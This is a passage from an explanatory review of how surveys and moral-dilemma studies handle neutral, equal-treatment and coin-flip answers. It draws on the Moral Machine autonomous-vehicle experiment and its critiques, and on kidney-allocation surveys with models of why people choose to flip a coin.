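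Weijters and colleagues expected ambivalent people to lean towards disagreement. If these people instead go by the most important attribute, the direction they lean should vary from question to question. That could help explain why the older polling experiments found modest shifts with no consistent direction.

Removing the neutral option also made people more averse to risk. The results in *Coping with Ambivalence* depended on how much respondents enjoy thinking (psychologists call this "need for cognition") and how well they tolerate ambiguity. Removing the option can therefore affect two groups differently even if their preferences are alike.

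In 2003, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson ran related experiments in which people chose between products and some participants could decline to choose. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) illustrates the main result with two options scored on two attributes. The average option scores 5 on both, and the other scores 10 on one and 0 on the other. When people could decline to choose, the average option lost a disproportionate share of its support. A forced choice therefore makes the average option look more popular than it is, because many undecided people settle for it.

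That fits the finding about risk but is harder to reconcile with the one about important attributes. If the option that scores 10 and 0 has its 10 on the attribute people care about most, the results from Nowlis and colleagues suggest that undecided people will choose it, while those from Dhar and Simonson suggest that they will choose the average one. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the other options and the stakes. Both sets of results imply that undecided people don't split evenly between the two.

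### Conflict and putting off the decision

Outside a survey, people can usually put a decision off, which is a kind of neutral answer. The best-known experiments on this are in *Choice under Conflict* (1992), by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir. Tversky and Shafir predicted that adding a second good option could make people more likely to put off choosing, because it creates conflict. This could never happen if people always picked whatever they valued most.

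*Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) describes an experiment in which some people chose between a 65% chance of winning $15 and a 30% chance of winning $35. Others chose between the same $15 gamble and a 65% chance of winning $14, which was an easy decision because the $15 gamble is plainly better. Anyone could pay $1 to add a third gamble, picked at random from a list. The first group, whose decision was hard, asked for another gamble 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the second group.

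In another experiment, 80 students earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire. Half could swap the money for a metal pen worth just over $2, and 25% of them kept the money. The other half could swap it for either that pen or a pair of plastic pens of similar value, and 53% of them kept the money. The extra refusals suggest that people kept the money because they couldn't decide between the pens. They can't be explained by people valuing the metal pen at less than $1.50, because both groups could choose it.

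These experiments are small. Each half had about 40 students, and the difference between the halves was about 11 people. Researchers have since re-examined the published data and run 40 larger replications of effects of this kind, with 26,703 participants in total. The results cast doubt on whether conflict reliably makes people defer. The experiments on removing the neutral option come from the same line of research, so some caution about them is reasonable too.

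People may also put off a choice for other reasons. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, reported seven studies in which people deferred more when the options were close in overall attractiveness. He found that this closeness, not the difficulty of trading one attribute against another, explained the results. On that view, declining to choose often means "too close to call", which is much nearer to indifference than to inner conflict. Bhatia and Mullett review evidence that people also defer more when both options are poor.

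*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost them money and gained them nothing. They did so regardless of how much the options conflicted, except when one option was clearly better. People may therefore give more neutral answers to a question about life and death than to one about pens, even if they find the two equally hard.

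### Why dropping and splitting can both go wrong

Splitting neutral answers evenly between the options assumes that the people who gave them would divide evenly if forced to choose, and dropping those answers assumes that they would divide like everyone else. The evidence above gives little reason to expect either. People who guess may divide about evenly, but people who are torn may choose the option that is better on the most important attribute.

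When the Swedish wolf question had no "don't know" option, 31% of respondents called an increase in the number of wolves good, 29% called it bad and 41% chose the middle (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Dropping the middle answers puts support at 52%, and splitting them evenly puts it at 51%. But about a quarter of the people who chose the middle said they wanted things to stay as they were. They were not neutral about an increase, and would presumably call it bad if forced to choose. If they all did so and the rest of the middle divided evenly, support would be 46%, so a forced choice would show a majority against the increase while both standard methods report a narrow majority in favour.

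This example makes the doubtful assumption that the people who took a side would have given the same answers without a middle option. *Rejectable Choice Sets* reports experiments on what happens when people may choose nothing. It argues that being able to refuse makes people ask which options are acceptable as well as which is best, and that this changes their preferences even if they never refuse. For example, a person comparing two phones may pick the one with the better camera, but may pay more attention to the battery when also deciding whether either phone is good enough to buy.

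In *The feeling of preference*, Sela and Simonson (2025) propose that people who don't feel they have a preference are more likely to hedge, put off the decision or pick a middle-of-the-road option. If they are right, removing the "no preference" button from a question with three or more options will lead some people without a preference to pick the compromise, and their answers will look the same as those of people who prefer it.

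### Which follow-up question to ask

No single follow-up question separates all the meanings of a neutral answer, so the choice depends on which confusion would do the most damage.

| Follow-up question | What it separates | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have no opinion, or an opinion in the middle? | A missing opinion from a middle one | One quick question |
| Do you lean towards one side? | A weak preference from no preference | One quick question |
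| Why did you choose that answer? | Lack of knowledge, mixed feelings and support for the status quo | A written answer, which someone must then sort |
| How good is each option, and how bad is it? | Ambivalence from indifference | Two ratings for each option |
| What if one option were slightly better? | Indifference from incomparability | A second comparison, and a check that the person sees the improvement |

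Interviewers need to ask these questions only of people who gave a neutral answer, so they add little time to the average interview. On the European Commission question, 312 of 1,029 people got the follow-up and 57 of those went on to explain themselves, which is roughly one extra question for every three people interviewed. At 15 seconds a question, that would add about five seconds to the average interview. Follow-ups to 20 such questions would add nearly two minutes, which is a real expense in a national survey and gives people another reason to rush.

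Written explanations take more work. In the two versions of the wolf question alone, 1,834 people chose the middle, and a coder who spent half a minute on each explanation would need about 15 hours.

None of these questions is a reliable test for satisficing, because a person who rushed the main question can rush the follow-up too. Response time may help, and an online survey can record it without extra effort from the respondent. In Bhatia and Mullett's model, people gather evidence about the options until one is far enough ahead, and defer if that hasn't happened by a time limit. The model implies that a neutral answer should be slow if it comes from a hard decision, so a neutral answer given after a second probably comes from someone who didn't need to think or didn't want to.

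A clearer label for the middle option would be simpler than any follow-up question, and Sturgis and his co-authors suggest looking for one. Höhne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, explain that "neither/nor" suggests indifference or having no position, while "partly/partly" suggests ambivalence. But respondents may not read labels so closely. When Höhne and Krebs gave 1,641 German smartphone users either "agree moderately" or "partly/partly" as the middle answer, the share choosing it differed significantly on only one of five questions (41% against 36%). They didn't test "neither/nor", so a better label may still help, but it can't yet replace a follow-up question.

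Researchers with thousands of neutral answers don't have to follow up on all of them. If they ask 200 randomly chosen people who picked the middle whether they had no opinion, they can estimate the share of hidden "don't knows" to within about seven percentage points.

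## The Moral Machine and the option to treat lives equally

Many of the neutral answers in the polls above came from people with no opinion. But in a moral dilemma, someone may refuse to take sides because they firmly believe that the difference between the two sides should not count. Suppose a driverless car can't avoid killing either a man or a woman. A person who thinks the car should ignore gender has a definite view on how to program it, but can't express that view if the only answers are "save the man" and "save the woman".

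The largest study of such dilemmas, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used a forced choice of this kind. Its website, launched in June 2016, collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included babies, executives, homeless people and pets.

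### How the choices become weights

The site presented dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the other twelve covered gender, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and the number of characters, with two dilemmas for each. An age dilemma, for example, set younger characters against older ones. The site also randomized which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

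This design allows about 26 million different dilemmas, too many for the researchers to count votes on each one. They used conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature matters when people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. For age, the calculation is

weight = share of younger characters spared − share of older characters spared

The other circumstances were random, so on average they favoured neither the young nor the old. The weight for age was 0.49. Since one group had to die in every dilemma, visitors must have spared the younger characters about 75% of the time. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high social status, but less strongly.

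Visitors could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. Someone who did that would spare the young in about half of the age dilemmas, because the group in the car's path was chosen at random. The Moral Machine therefore had an indirect neutral option for each trait, but visitors had to think of it themselves.

The weight for age doesn't show how many visitors ignored age. If a share e of them ignored it and everyone else always saved the young, the weight would be 1 − e. Two populations that would probably want cars to behave differently could therefore both produce a weight of 0.49. In one, 51% of people ignore age and the rest always save the young. In the other, everyone leans towards the young and saves them about three times out of four.

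Governments have to decide which kind of self-driving car to allow. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed rules prohibiting these cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues noted that this clashed with Moral Machine respondents' strong preference for saving the young, and warned of a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

AI researchers also use the human weights as a standard for language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each model by the distance between its nine weights and the human ones, so giving no weight to gender or social status would count against a model.

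### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people would choose equal treatment if they could. For their main study, they recruited samples in the US and the UK that roughly matched the national populations, and kept the 2,352 people who passed all the attention checks. Everyone answered separate questions about eight of the Moral Machine's nine traits, all except species. A randomly chosen 1,129 people had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

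People who were forced to choose gave answers that closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% of them chose to save women over men. Among people who also had the option to treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The two gender results are compatible. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so at least 87% of the people who want equal treatment would save the women if they had to choose. Their forced answer is a real preference about what to do if equal treatment were impossible, but it isn't how they want a car programmed.

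Bigman and Gray support this reading with a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but few would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

In another study, they measured support for equality by making it one of two choices, with no neutral option. They asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features.

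Nobody could have chosen equal treatment merely to avoid taking a side, so this is a useful check on the main study. But the question grouped several traits together. Someone who wanted cars to favour children but was appalled at the idea of favouring the rich might well have rejected them all. We therefore can't tell from the 89.9% figure how many people object to using age alone.

### The missing word "kill"

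The Moral Machine team responded alongside the critique in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that their visitors had no way to state a preference for equality, but objected to the wording of the new answer. The two unequal answers specified whom the car would kill, while the new one did not mention killing. They suggested an equally valid wording, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which describes the same policy but is much less appealing.

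Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. They offered another 843 Americans a third answer, that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). On lawfulness, however, 53.1% wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it, whereas equal treatment had been the most common answer in the main study.

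Awad and colleagues found that the new wording reduced support for the equality answer by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They considered this wording only halfway to the harsher version they had in mind, so a harsher one might have reduced support further.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, though. The main study used British and American samples chosen to resemble the population, while the reworded version went only to Americans from a different online panel. The change of sample could explain part of the 27-point drop, but probably not all of it. A split-ballot experiment would have measured the effect of the wording directly.

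The reply also argued that asking about one trait at a time can encourage people to give the answer that sounds best, whereas the Moral Machine makes them weigh several priorities against each other. It added that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, and that if millions had done so, age would have ranked at the bottom. This is true if nearly everyone ignored age, but if only half did, its weight would still be about 0.5, as the formula above shows, and it would rank near the top.

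### What the sliders measured

The strongest evidence in the reply came from a part of the website that the team had not analysed in 2018. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each trait. The age slider ran from a picture of a baby to a picture of an elderly person. Users could set it in the middle to value the two equally, a neutral option with no text to make it sound attractive.

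Awad and colleagues reported the settings of 585,531 people. Users clearly favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who crossed legally over those who didn't. These four preferences were also strong in the dilemmas. Equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course, all of which had little effect on people's choices in the dilemmas.

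Social status was the exception. Users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they most often chose equality. Awad and colleagues conceded the critique's central point for this one trait, concluding that the choices in the dilemmas may reveal a bias against people of low status that users would not want a car to act on.

The site started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. People who adjust a number they are given often stop too close to it. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but they may not have reconsidered all nine.

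The team therefore repeated the analysis using only the sliders that people had moved, which left between 190,862 and 581,496 users per trait. They found the same pattern, so the result wasn't produced by people leaving the sliders alone. But this analysis doesn't remove the starting position's influence on where people moved the sliders. It also excludes people who wanted equality and left their slider alone because it began in the middle.

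It is also unclear what users thought they were reporting. The reply says that the sliders let them express how important each trait should be, but the 2018 paper says that users could edit the summary of their decisions and report how important they thought each trait had been. Under the second description, a user who had saved the children in both age dilemmas could honestly move the slider towards the baby and still want cars to ignore age.

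These problems affect the results for age and status differently. The starting positions pulled users towards their earlier choices. The gap on status appeared despite that pull, so the real gap may be larger. The preference for the young is weaker evidence because it is in the same direction as the pull, but it could still be genuine, since the setting was far from equality for a very large number of people.

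### What "equally" leaves undecided

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that what people want should be called "impartiality" rather than "equality". They use the word in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense, in which a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration has no influence on it. Someone who wants a car to treat a man and a woman equally wants it to ignore their gender, but the programmer still needs a rule for what the car should do when it is about to hit one of them.

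Several rules are impartial but result in different people dying. Suppose the car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man.

- If the rule is to stay on course, the woman dies.
- If the rule is to choose at random, each has a 50% chance of dying.
- If the rule is to alternate, the victim depends on what the car did last time.
- If the rule is to save as many lives as possible, it gives no answer, because one person dies either way.

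Staying on course is impartial between the woman and the man, because gender plays no part in who dies. But it doesn't give them equal chances, since she dies only for happening to be in the way.

A rule can also be impartial and still lead to a bad result. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule of always staying on course would kill both, and choosing at random among all three options would kill both a third of the time. A sensible programmer would first exclude the option that kills both and then choose at random between the other two.

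The researchers tested three rules on 102 people in November 2023. Everyone answered nine questions, pairing each of three dilemmas (a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman) with each of three versions of the third answer. In one version, the car would alternate between "running over the doctor (killing the doctor)" and running over the homeless person. That wording mentioned the killing, which addressed the complaint about the missing word.

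Overall, people chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. Support varied with the rule, from 76% when the car would stay on course to 67% when it would choose at random and 61% when it would alternate. Support varied even more with the dilemma, from 90% for gender to 74% for status and 41% for age.

The same people saw all three rules, so the differences in results can't come from different samples. When the rule changed from staying on course to alternating, at least 15% of the answers must have changed from the impartial option to a named victim.

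The popularity of staying on course is harder to interpret. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people like it because nobody deliberately decides to kill. If so, some of those who chose it may have cared more about inaction than about impartiality, and might have chosen it even in a dilemma where they wanted the car to take the victims' traits into account.

In Bigman and Gray's main study, 77.3% wanted to treat young and old equally, and 61.1% did with the reworded answer. When the answer named a specific rule, only 41.2% chose it, and a majority of 58.8% saved the young. The drop from 77.3% to 41.2% is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the newest study is small. The wording probably accounts for much of the drop, but the three studies also used different samples.

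The traits nevertheless come out in much the same order whichever method researchers use.

| Trait | Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, reworded answer) | Slider settings (Awad and colleagues) | Follow an impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | Most often equal | 89.5% |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Most often equal | Not asked |
| Social status | 84.7% | Most often equal | 73.5% |
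| Age | 61.1% | Favour the young | 41.2% |
| Lawfulness | At most 46.9% | Favour the lawful | Not asked |

The wording of the third answer seems to affect how many people choose it much more than it affects which traits they most want a car to ignore. A regulator could fairly conclude from all three methods that people don't want cars to consider gender. On age, the methods give no stable majority, so a regulator who quoted only one percentage would mislead people.

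### Leaving the decision to chance

A coin flip can express indecision, as in the kidney dilemmas mentioned earlier, but it can also be what someone thinks is right. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in 2021 that people were less outraged by cars that killed at random than by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group, even when they did not favour that group. Paulo and colleagues think people like the random car for its impartiality rather than its randomness. Their own results fit that interpretation, since staying on course was more popular than choosing at random.

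Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, offered people a random choice alongside a less harmful option. In a German laboratory, students did a tedious task and earned an average of €8.70. Some then had to either decide whether one other person or two would lose their earnings, or let a computer choose at random. Taking the money from one person does less harm, so choosing at random meant accepting a 50% chance of the worse outcome.

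When the losses were hypothetical, 18 of 52 deciders (34.6%) chose at random, compared with 23 of 50 (46%) when the losses were real. With so few people, this difference is only weak evidence that real consequences make randomness more appealing. The results more strongly support the conclusion that many people will choose at random even when their choice costs somebody money.

The deciders who chose at random may just have wanted to avoid responsibility. The design rules out one form of avoidance, because deciders knew they would find out who had lost the money. To test for other forms, the researchers asked 72 different students to divide 100 points between three deciders according to how moral their choices were. Half gave the most points to the person who chose at random, and 45.8% gave the most to the person who took the money from one participant. Bodenschatz and colleagues concluded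 that moral considerations explain the random choices. The ratings show that many students consider randomness morally right, but the raters hadn't made the decision themselves, so their ratings can't establish why the deciders chose as they did. An earlier survey of 330 people, *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, also found that people considered random decisions the most just, though slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

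The researchers then gave American participants two life-and-death cases. In one, a car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, and 30.6% of 389 people wanted it to choose at random. In the other, an algorithm had to send the only available specialist to one of two COVID-19 patients. One was 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. Of 372 people, 51.1% wanted the algorithm to choose at random.

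People probably had different mixes of reasons for choosing the neutral option in these two cases. In the hospital case, each patient has an advantage over the other, so some people may have chosen the lottery because they couldn't rank the two. That explanation is less plausible in the car case, because someone who is indifferent between killing one pedestrian and killing another should stop being indifferent when a second person is added to one side. Unless the 30.6% thought two deaths were no worse than one, they were following a principle, such as giving everyone an equal chance, even though this meant more expected deaths.

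Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, suggests that this principle may have a practical benefit. Many people approve of cars that minimize deaths but don't want to buy one that would be certain to sacrifice them, and a lottery might be a compromise.

### Counting an equality answer

The methods for handling neutral answers give strange results when the neutral answer is a moral position. In Bigman and Gray's main study, 1,223 people had the option to treat men and women equally, and only 2.1% chose something else. If an analyst drops the equality answers, the remaining people, roughly 26, decide which gender a car should save.

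Splitting the equality answers evenly works better in this case. It gives women between 49% and 51% of the total, or a margin of almost 0 in the Bradley-Terry model, whereas the forced choices would give a margin of nearly 2 in favour of women. A system that learned a margin of 0 would ignore gender, as most of these people wanted. But that margin wouldn't determine whether the system should stay on course or choose at random. As with any balanced labels, agreement on equality and an even split in opinion could both produce it.

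Labelling the third answer "no preference" would create another problem, because people who insist on equal treatment do have a preference. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) offered 406 people a "no preference" answer in dilemmas that varied the number of people at risk and the colour of the traffic light. Participants chose it in 18.9% of cases, far less often than people chose equal treatment in most of the studies above. Part of the difference must come from what the dilemmas varied, since people tend to want cars to save more lives and to favour those who obey the law. The researchers found nothing in the scenarios that predicted who would answer "no preference", and couldn't tell whether those answers reflected stable views or chance.

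A better question would describe what the car will do and who will die under every answer, including the impartial one. It would also offer more than one impartial rule, because a person who rejects alternating may accept staying on course. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) applies a similar idea to other moral dilemmas by adding a compromise and a reframed alternative to the original two options. Researchers who also want to know about the tiebreaker can separately tell people that equal treatment is impossible and ask whom they would save.

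## Kidney allocation with a coin-flip option

If two patients need the same kidney, a coin flip can decide who gets it without anyone judging who deserves it more. McElfresh and colleagues offered people that option in two surveys. The first works like a split-ballot experiment, and the researchers published the votes on every question, so readers can see how the neutral answers are redistributed when that option is removed.

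They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them 15 pairs of patients. The patients differed in age, number of dependent children and number of alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis. The instructions explained that whoever missed out would stay on dialysis and would probably die within a year. One group of 62 people could choose either patient or flip a coin. Another 60 people had to choose a patient. (An appendix gives the groups as 60 and 59, but the votes add up only with the larger numbers.)

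On every question, the same patient came out ahead in both groups. These are the votes over all 15 questions:

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | Not offered |

Coin flips made up 30% of the first group's answers. The more popular patients get 88.7% of the votes if an analyst drops the coin flips and 77.3% if the analyst splits them evenly. The group that had to choose gave those patients 83.4%, so dropping the coin flips overshoots the forced result by about five percentage points, and splitting them undershoots it by about six.

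Here the coin-flip option changes only the size of the win, whereas the neutral option in the earlier invented vote between X and Y changed the winner. The pooled votes would give a Bradley-Terry margin of 2.06 after dropping the coin-flip votes, 1.22 after splitting them and 1.62 under forced choice.

### How people choose when they can't flip

McElfresh and colleagues don't estimate how the people who flipped the coin would have voted without it, but their totals allow an estimate. If the group with the coin option had divided as the group without it did, the more popular patients would have received 83.4% of its 930 answers, or 776. They received 581, so the other 195 would have had to come from the 275 flips. That means 71% of the flips would have gone to the more popular patients and 29% to the less popular ones.

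This calculation assumes that the two groups were alike and that everyone who chose a patient when the coin was available would have chosen the same patient without it. The second assumption is doubtful, given the evidence above that being able to refuse changes how people compare options. The 71% could also be off by about ten points in either direction by chance alone, and by more because each person answered 15 questions. Still, an uneven split fits the consumer experiments, in which ambivalent people leaned one way without a neutral option.

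Forced votes from people who would rather flip a coin affect the less popular patients' totals most. If the same 62 people had been forced to choose, they would have given those patients about 154 votes, about 80 of them from people who preferred to flip. On the fifth question, nobody chose the less popular patient when they could flip a coin, but nine of the 60 people who had to choose did. An engineer who saw only the forced votes would think those nine disagreed with the majority.

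The 71% is an average over questions that differ a great deal, as these four show:

| Question | Votes with a coin (more popular, less popular, flip) | Forced votes | Share if flips are dropped | Share if flips are split | Forced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31, 5, 26 | 38, 22 | 86% | 71% | 63% |
| 4 | 40, 13, 9 | 42, 18 | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 5 | 37, 0, 25 | 51, 9 | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 22, 5, 35 | 54, 6 | 81% | 64% | 90% |

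(The paper prints 2 flips for question 1, but both the size of the group and the overall total require 26.)

The same calculation suggests that people who would have flipped the coin favoured the more popular patient by 97 to 3 on question 10, but favoured the less popular patient by 68 to 32 on question 1. These estimates are rough because they rest on about 60 people per group, but the difference is large enough that no fixed rule for dividing coin flips between the patients is likely to work on both questions.

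Question 10 is the most troubling for anyone who relies on forced choices, because more than half of the people who could flip a coin did so, yet 90% of those who had to choose picked the same patient. On question 4 the forced vote was much closer, at 70%, but only nine people flipped the coin. Across all 15 questions, the correlation between the size of the forced majority and the number of flips is almost exactly zero. Fifteen questions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but these data give no reason to think that a lopsided forced vote means few people wanted a neutral option.

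Later work on kidney allocation often assumes that a lopsided vote reflects a large difference between the patients. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who choose between two patients with no third answer. One version treats inconsistent answers as noise that grows when the patients are close in value. Under that assumption, the 54 to 6 vote on question 10 would indicate a wide gap between the patients. The vote could instead come from a small difference that nearly everyone sees but many think should not decide who lives.

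McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The researchers suggest that forced choices may therefore be biased against people who drink more than average. Like the forced choices between men and women in the driverless-car dilemmas, the forced choices here show whom people would pick but not whether they think the difference should count.

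### Repeated answers from the same people

McElfresh and colleagues tested dropping and splitting separately with Pearson's chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. They rejected both methods, each at p < 0.01. But the test requires independent votes, and the 1,555 votes used to test dropping came from 122 people. One person's answers probably resemble each other. Someone who doesn't care about drinking, for instance, may repeatedly side with the less popular patient. The researchers don't describe any adjustment for this.

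A common rough correction divides the test statistic by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. The statistic for dropping works out at about 8.5, and it has to exceed 3.84 to pass the usual 5% threshold. With 15 answers each, a correlation of about 0.09 would be enough to make it fail. The statistic for splitting is about 11.1, which would fail at a correlation of about 0.13. Correlations of that size are quite possible, so the published p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

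The results on individual questions are somewhat reassuring. Dropping the coin flips gave the more popular patient a larger share than the forced vote did on 13 of the 15 questions, and splitting them gave a smaller share on 11. But the same people answered all 15 questions, so the results are not independent. The researchers put the anonymized responses online, so someone could settle the question by repeating the test with people, instead of votes, as the unit.

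### Five reasons for flipping

McElfresh and colleagues turned the four explanations for indecision listed near the start into mathematical models, and added a fifth in which people flip because the difference is large. In each one, a person places a value u on each patient and has a threshold λ (lambda). The person gives a score to each of the three answers, and the chance of giving an answer is

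P(answer) = exp(score of that answer) / sum of exp(score) over all three answers

The models differ only in how they calculate the scores. In the table, "gap" means the size of the difference between u(A) and u(B), and the score for choosing B comes from swapping A and B.

| Reason for flipping | Score for choosing A | Score for flipping |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
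| The difference is large | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × gap − λ |
| Both options are bad | u(A) | λ |
| Both options are good | u(A) | 2 × the lower of u(A) and u(B) − λ |
| Neither is better on every feature | A's smallest lead over B on any feature | λ |

Without the randomness, someone following the first model flips the coin whenever the gap is below the threshold, and someone following the second flips when the gap is above it. Under the third model, they flip when both values are below the threshold. The fourth model should make them flip when both values are above the threshold, but the score as printed also requires the lower value to exceed the threshold by at least the gap.

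The fifth model compares the patients on each feature separately. With a threshold of zero, the person flips the coin if patient A is younger and patient B has more children, because each patient trails the other on one feature. Making A slightly younger doesn't change this as long as B still has more children. This model is the closest of the five to incomparability because a small improvement to one patient doesn't change the neutral answer.

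Some invented values show how differently the first four models behave. With a threshold of 1, the chance of a coin flip is:

| Reason for flipping | Values 2 and 1.5 | Values −1.5 and −2 | Values 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | 55% | 55% | 5% |
| The difference is large | 31% | 31% | 95% |
| Both options are bad | 19% | 88% | 27% |
| Both options are good | 38% | 2% | 0.1% |

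The first two pairs have the same gap of 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry model would make the same prediction for both. But if people flip because both options are bad, the second pair produces far more flips than the first. If they flip because both are good, it produces far fewer. Coin flips could therefore carry information about how good the options are in absolute terms, which no set of forced choices in the Bradley-Terry model can provide. Recording the flip as a tie throws that information away, and suits only people who flip because the difference is small. (Models that give ties their own probability come later.)

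None of the five models describes a person who is rushing, or one who believes that every patient deserves an equal chance whatever their age or habits. A person with that belief would flip the coin for every pair. The first model could produce the same answers with a very high threshold, but it would misdescribe the reason for them.

### A model of forced answers

The researchers also needed to explain what someone does when they would like to flip a coin but can't. They propose a two-stage process. The person first draws an answer at random from the three probabilities above. If the draw is a patient, that is the answer. If it is the coin flip, one of two things happens:

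- with probability q, the person keeps drawing until a patient comes up;
- with probability 1 − q, the person picks one of the two patients at random, with equal chances.

McElfresh and colleagues describe the rule this way in words, but their equation attaches q to the random pick and 1 − q to the repeated draws, in both the preprint and the published version. The slip reverses what a given q means. It doesn't affect how well the model can fit, because the fitting procedure can use any q between 0 and 1.

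Drawing again has the same effect as dropping the coin flips, and picking at random has the same effect as splitting them evenly. The model therefore predicts that each person's forced result falls between the results of the two standard methods. The pooled votes fit the model if q is about 0.54, which would mean that people settle slightly more than half of their blocked coin flips according to their leanings and pick at random on the rest.

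The individual questions fit less well. The forced share was below both methods' figures on four of the 15 questions, including question 1, and above both on two, including question 10. Small samples could explain several of these misses. Others could arise because people who flip most often may have different leanings from those who rarely flip. Someone who always flips on the one-drink pair may still prefer the lighter drinker, but the votes of those who chose don't include that preference.

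### No single model fits everyone

A second, larger survey tested the five models. Each participant judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients, who were aged 25 to 70, had up to two dependants and drank one to five drinks. A few extra pairs included a patient who had already died, to identify participants who weren't paying attention. After exclusions, there were 132 participants with the coin-flip option and 132 without it.

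Of those who could flip, 26 never did, and the researchers left them out of the model comparison. For everyone else, they fitted each model to half of that person's answers and used it to predict the other half. They also tried three alternatives: a standard logit model, random answering, and a small neural network that could learn any pattern. This is how many people each one fitted best:

| Model | Could flip a coin (106 people) | Had to choose (132 people) |
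|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | 29 | 26 |
| The difference is large | 11 | 31 |
| Both options are bad | 8 | 1 |
| Both options are good | 22 | 1 |
| Neither is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random answering | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

Among people who could choose the coin flip, each model was the best predictor for less than a third of them. The neural network was best for slightly more people than the small-difference model, but it predicted the typical person's answers poorly. Its median score on the held-out answers corresponds to giving each actual answer a 32% chance, about the same as treating the three answers as equally likely. The median scores for the small-difference and both-good models correspond to about 43% and 44%.

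These differences are small, and each contest had only 20 held-out answers per person, so chance must have decided some of the contests. The results make it unlikely that everyone flips for the same reason, but they are much weaker evidence about why any particular person flips. The feature-by-feature model did badly throughout, which suggests that people usually weigh age against drinking and children instead of choosing a patient only when that patient is better on every feature.

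McElfresh and colleagues were surprised that the large-difference model did so well, since it assumes that people flip a coin when one patient is clearly preferable. The model may describe people who flip when a patient's drinking would otherwise decide the matter, because they refuse to let it. They were also puzzled that the both-good model fitted many people who could flip but almost nobody who had to choose.

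The forced group's results may instead come from the models' formulas and the limits on their weights. Without a coin-flip option, each model's predictions depend only on the difference between its scores for the two patients. That difference is 2(u(A) − u(B)) in the small-difference and large-difference models, and u(A) − u(B) in the both-good, both-bad and standard models. The researchers searched only for feature weights between −1 and 1, so the last three models couldn't always match the first two by doubling their weights. This would produce the pattern in the results, where the two difference models tie and the other three do worse by about the same amount. The forced answers are therefore weak evidence about which reason for indecision is correct, and the claim that modelling indecision improves predictions rests mainly on people who could flip.

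The underlying priorities looked much the same in both groups. Whichever model was used, people tended to favour younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependants. Removing the coin-flip option seems to have changed how people expressed these priorities more than it changed the priorities themselves.

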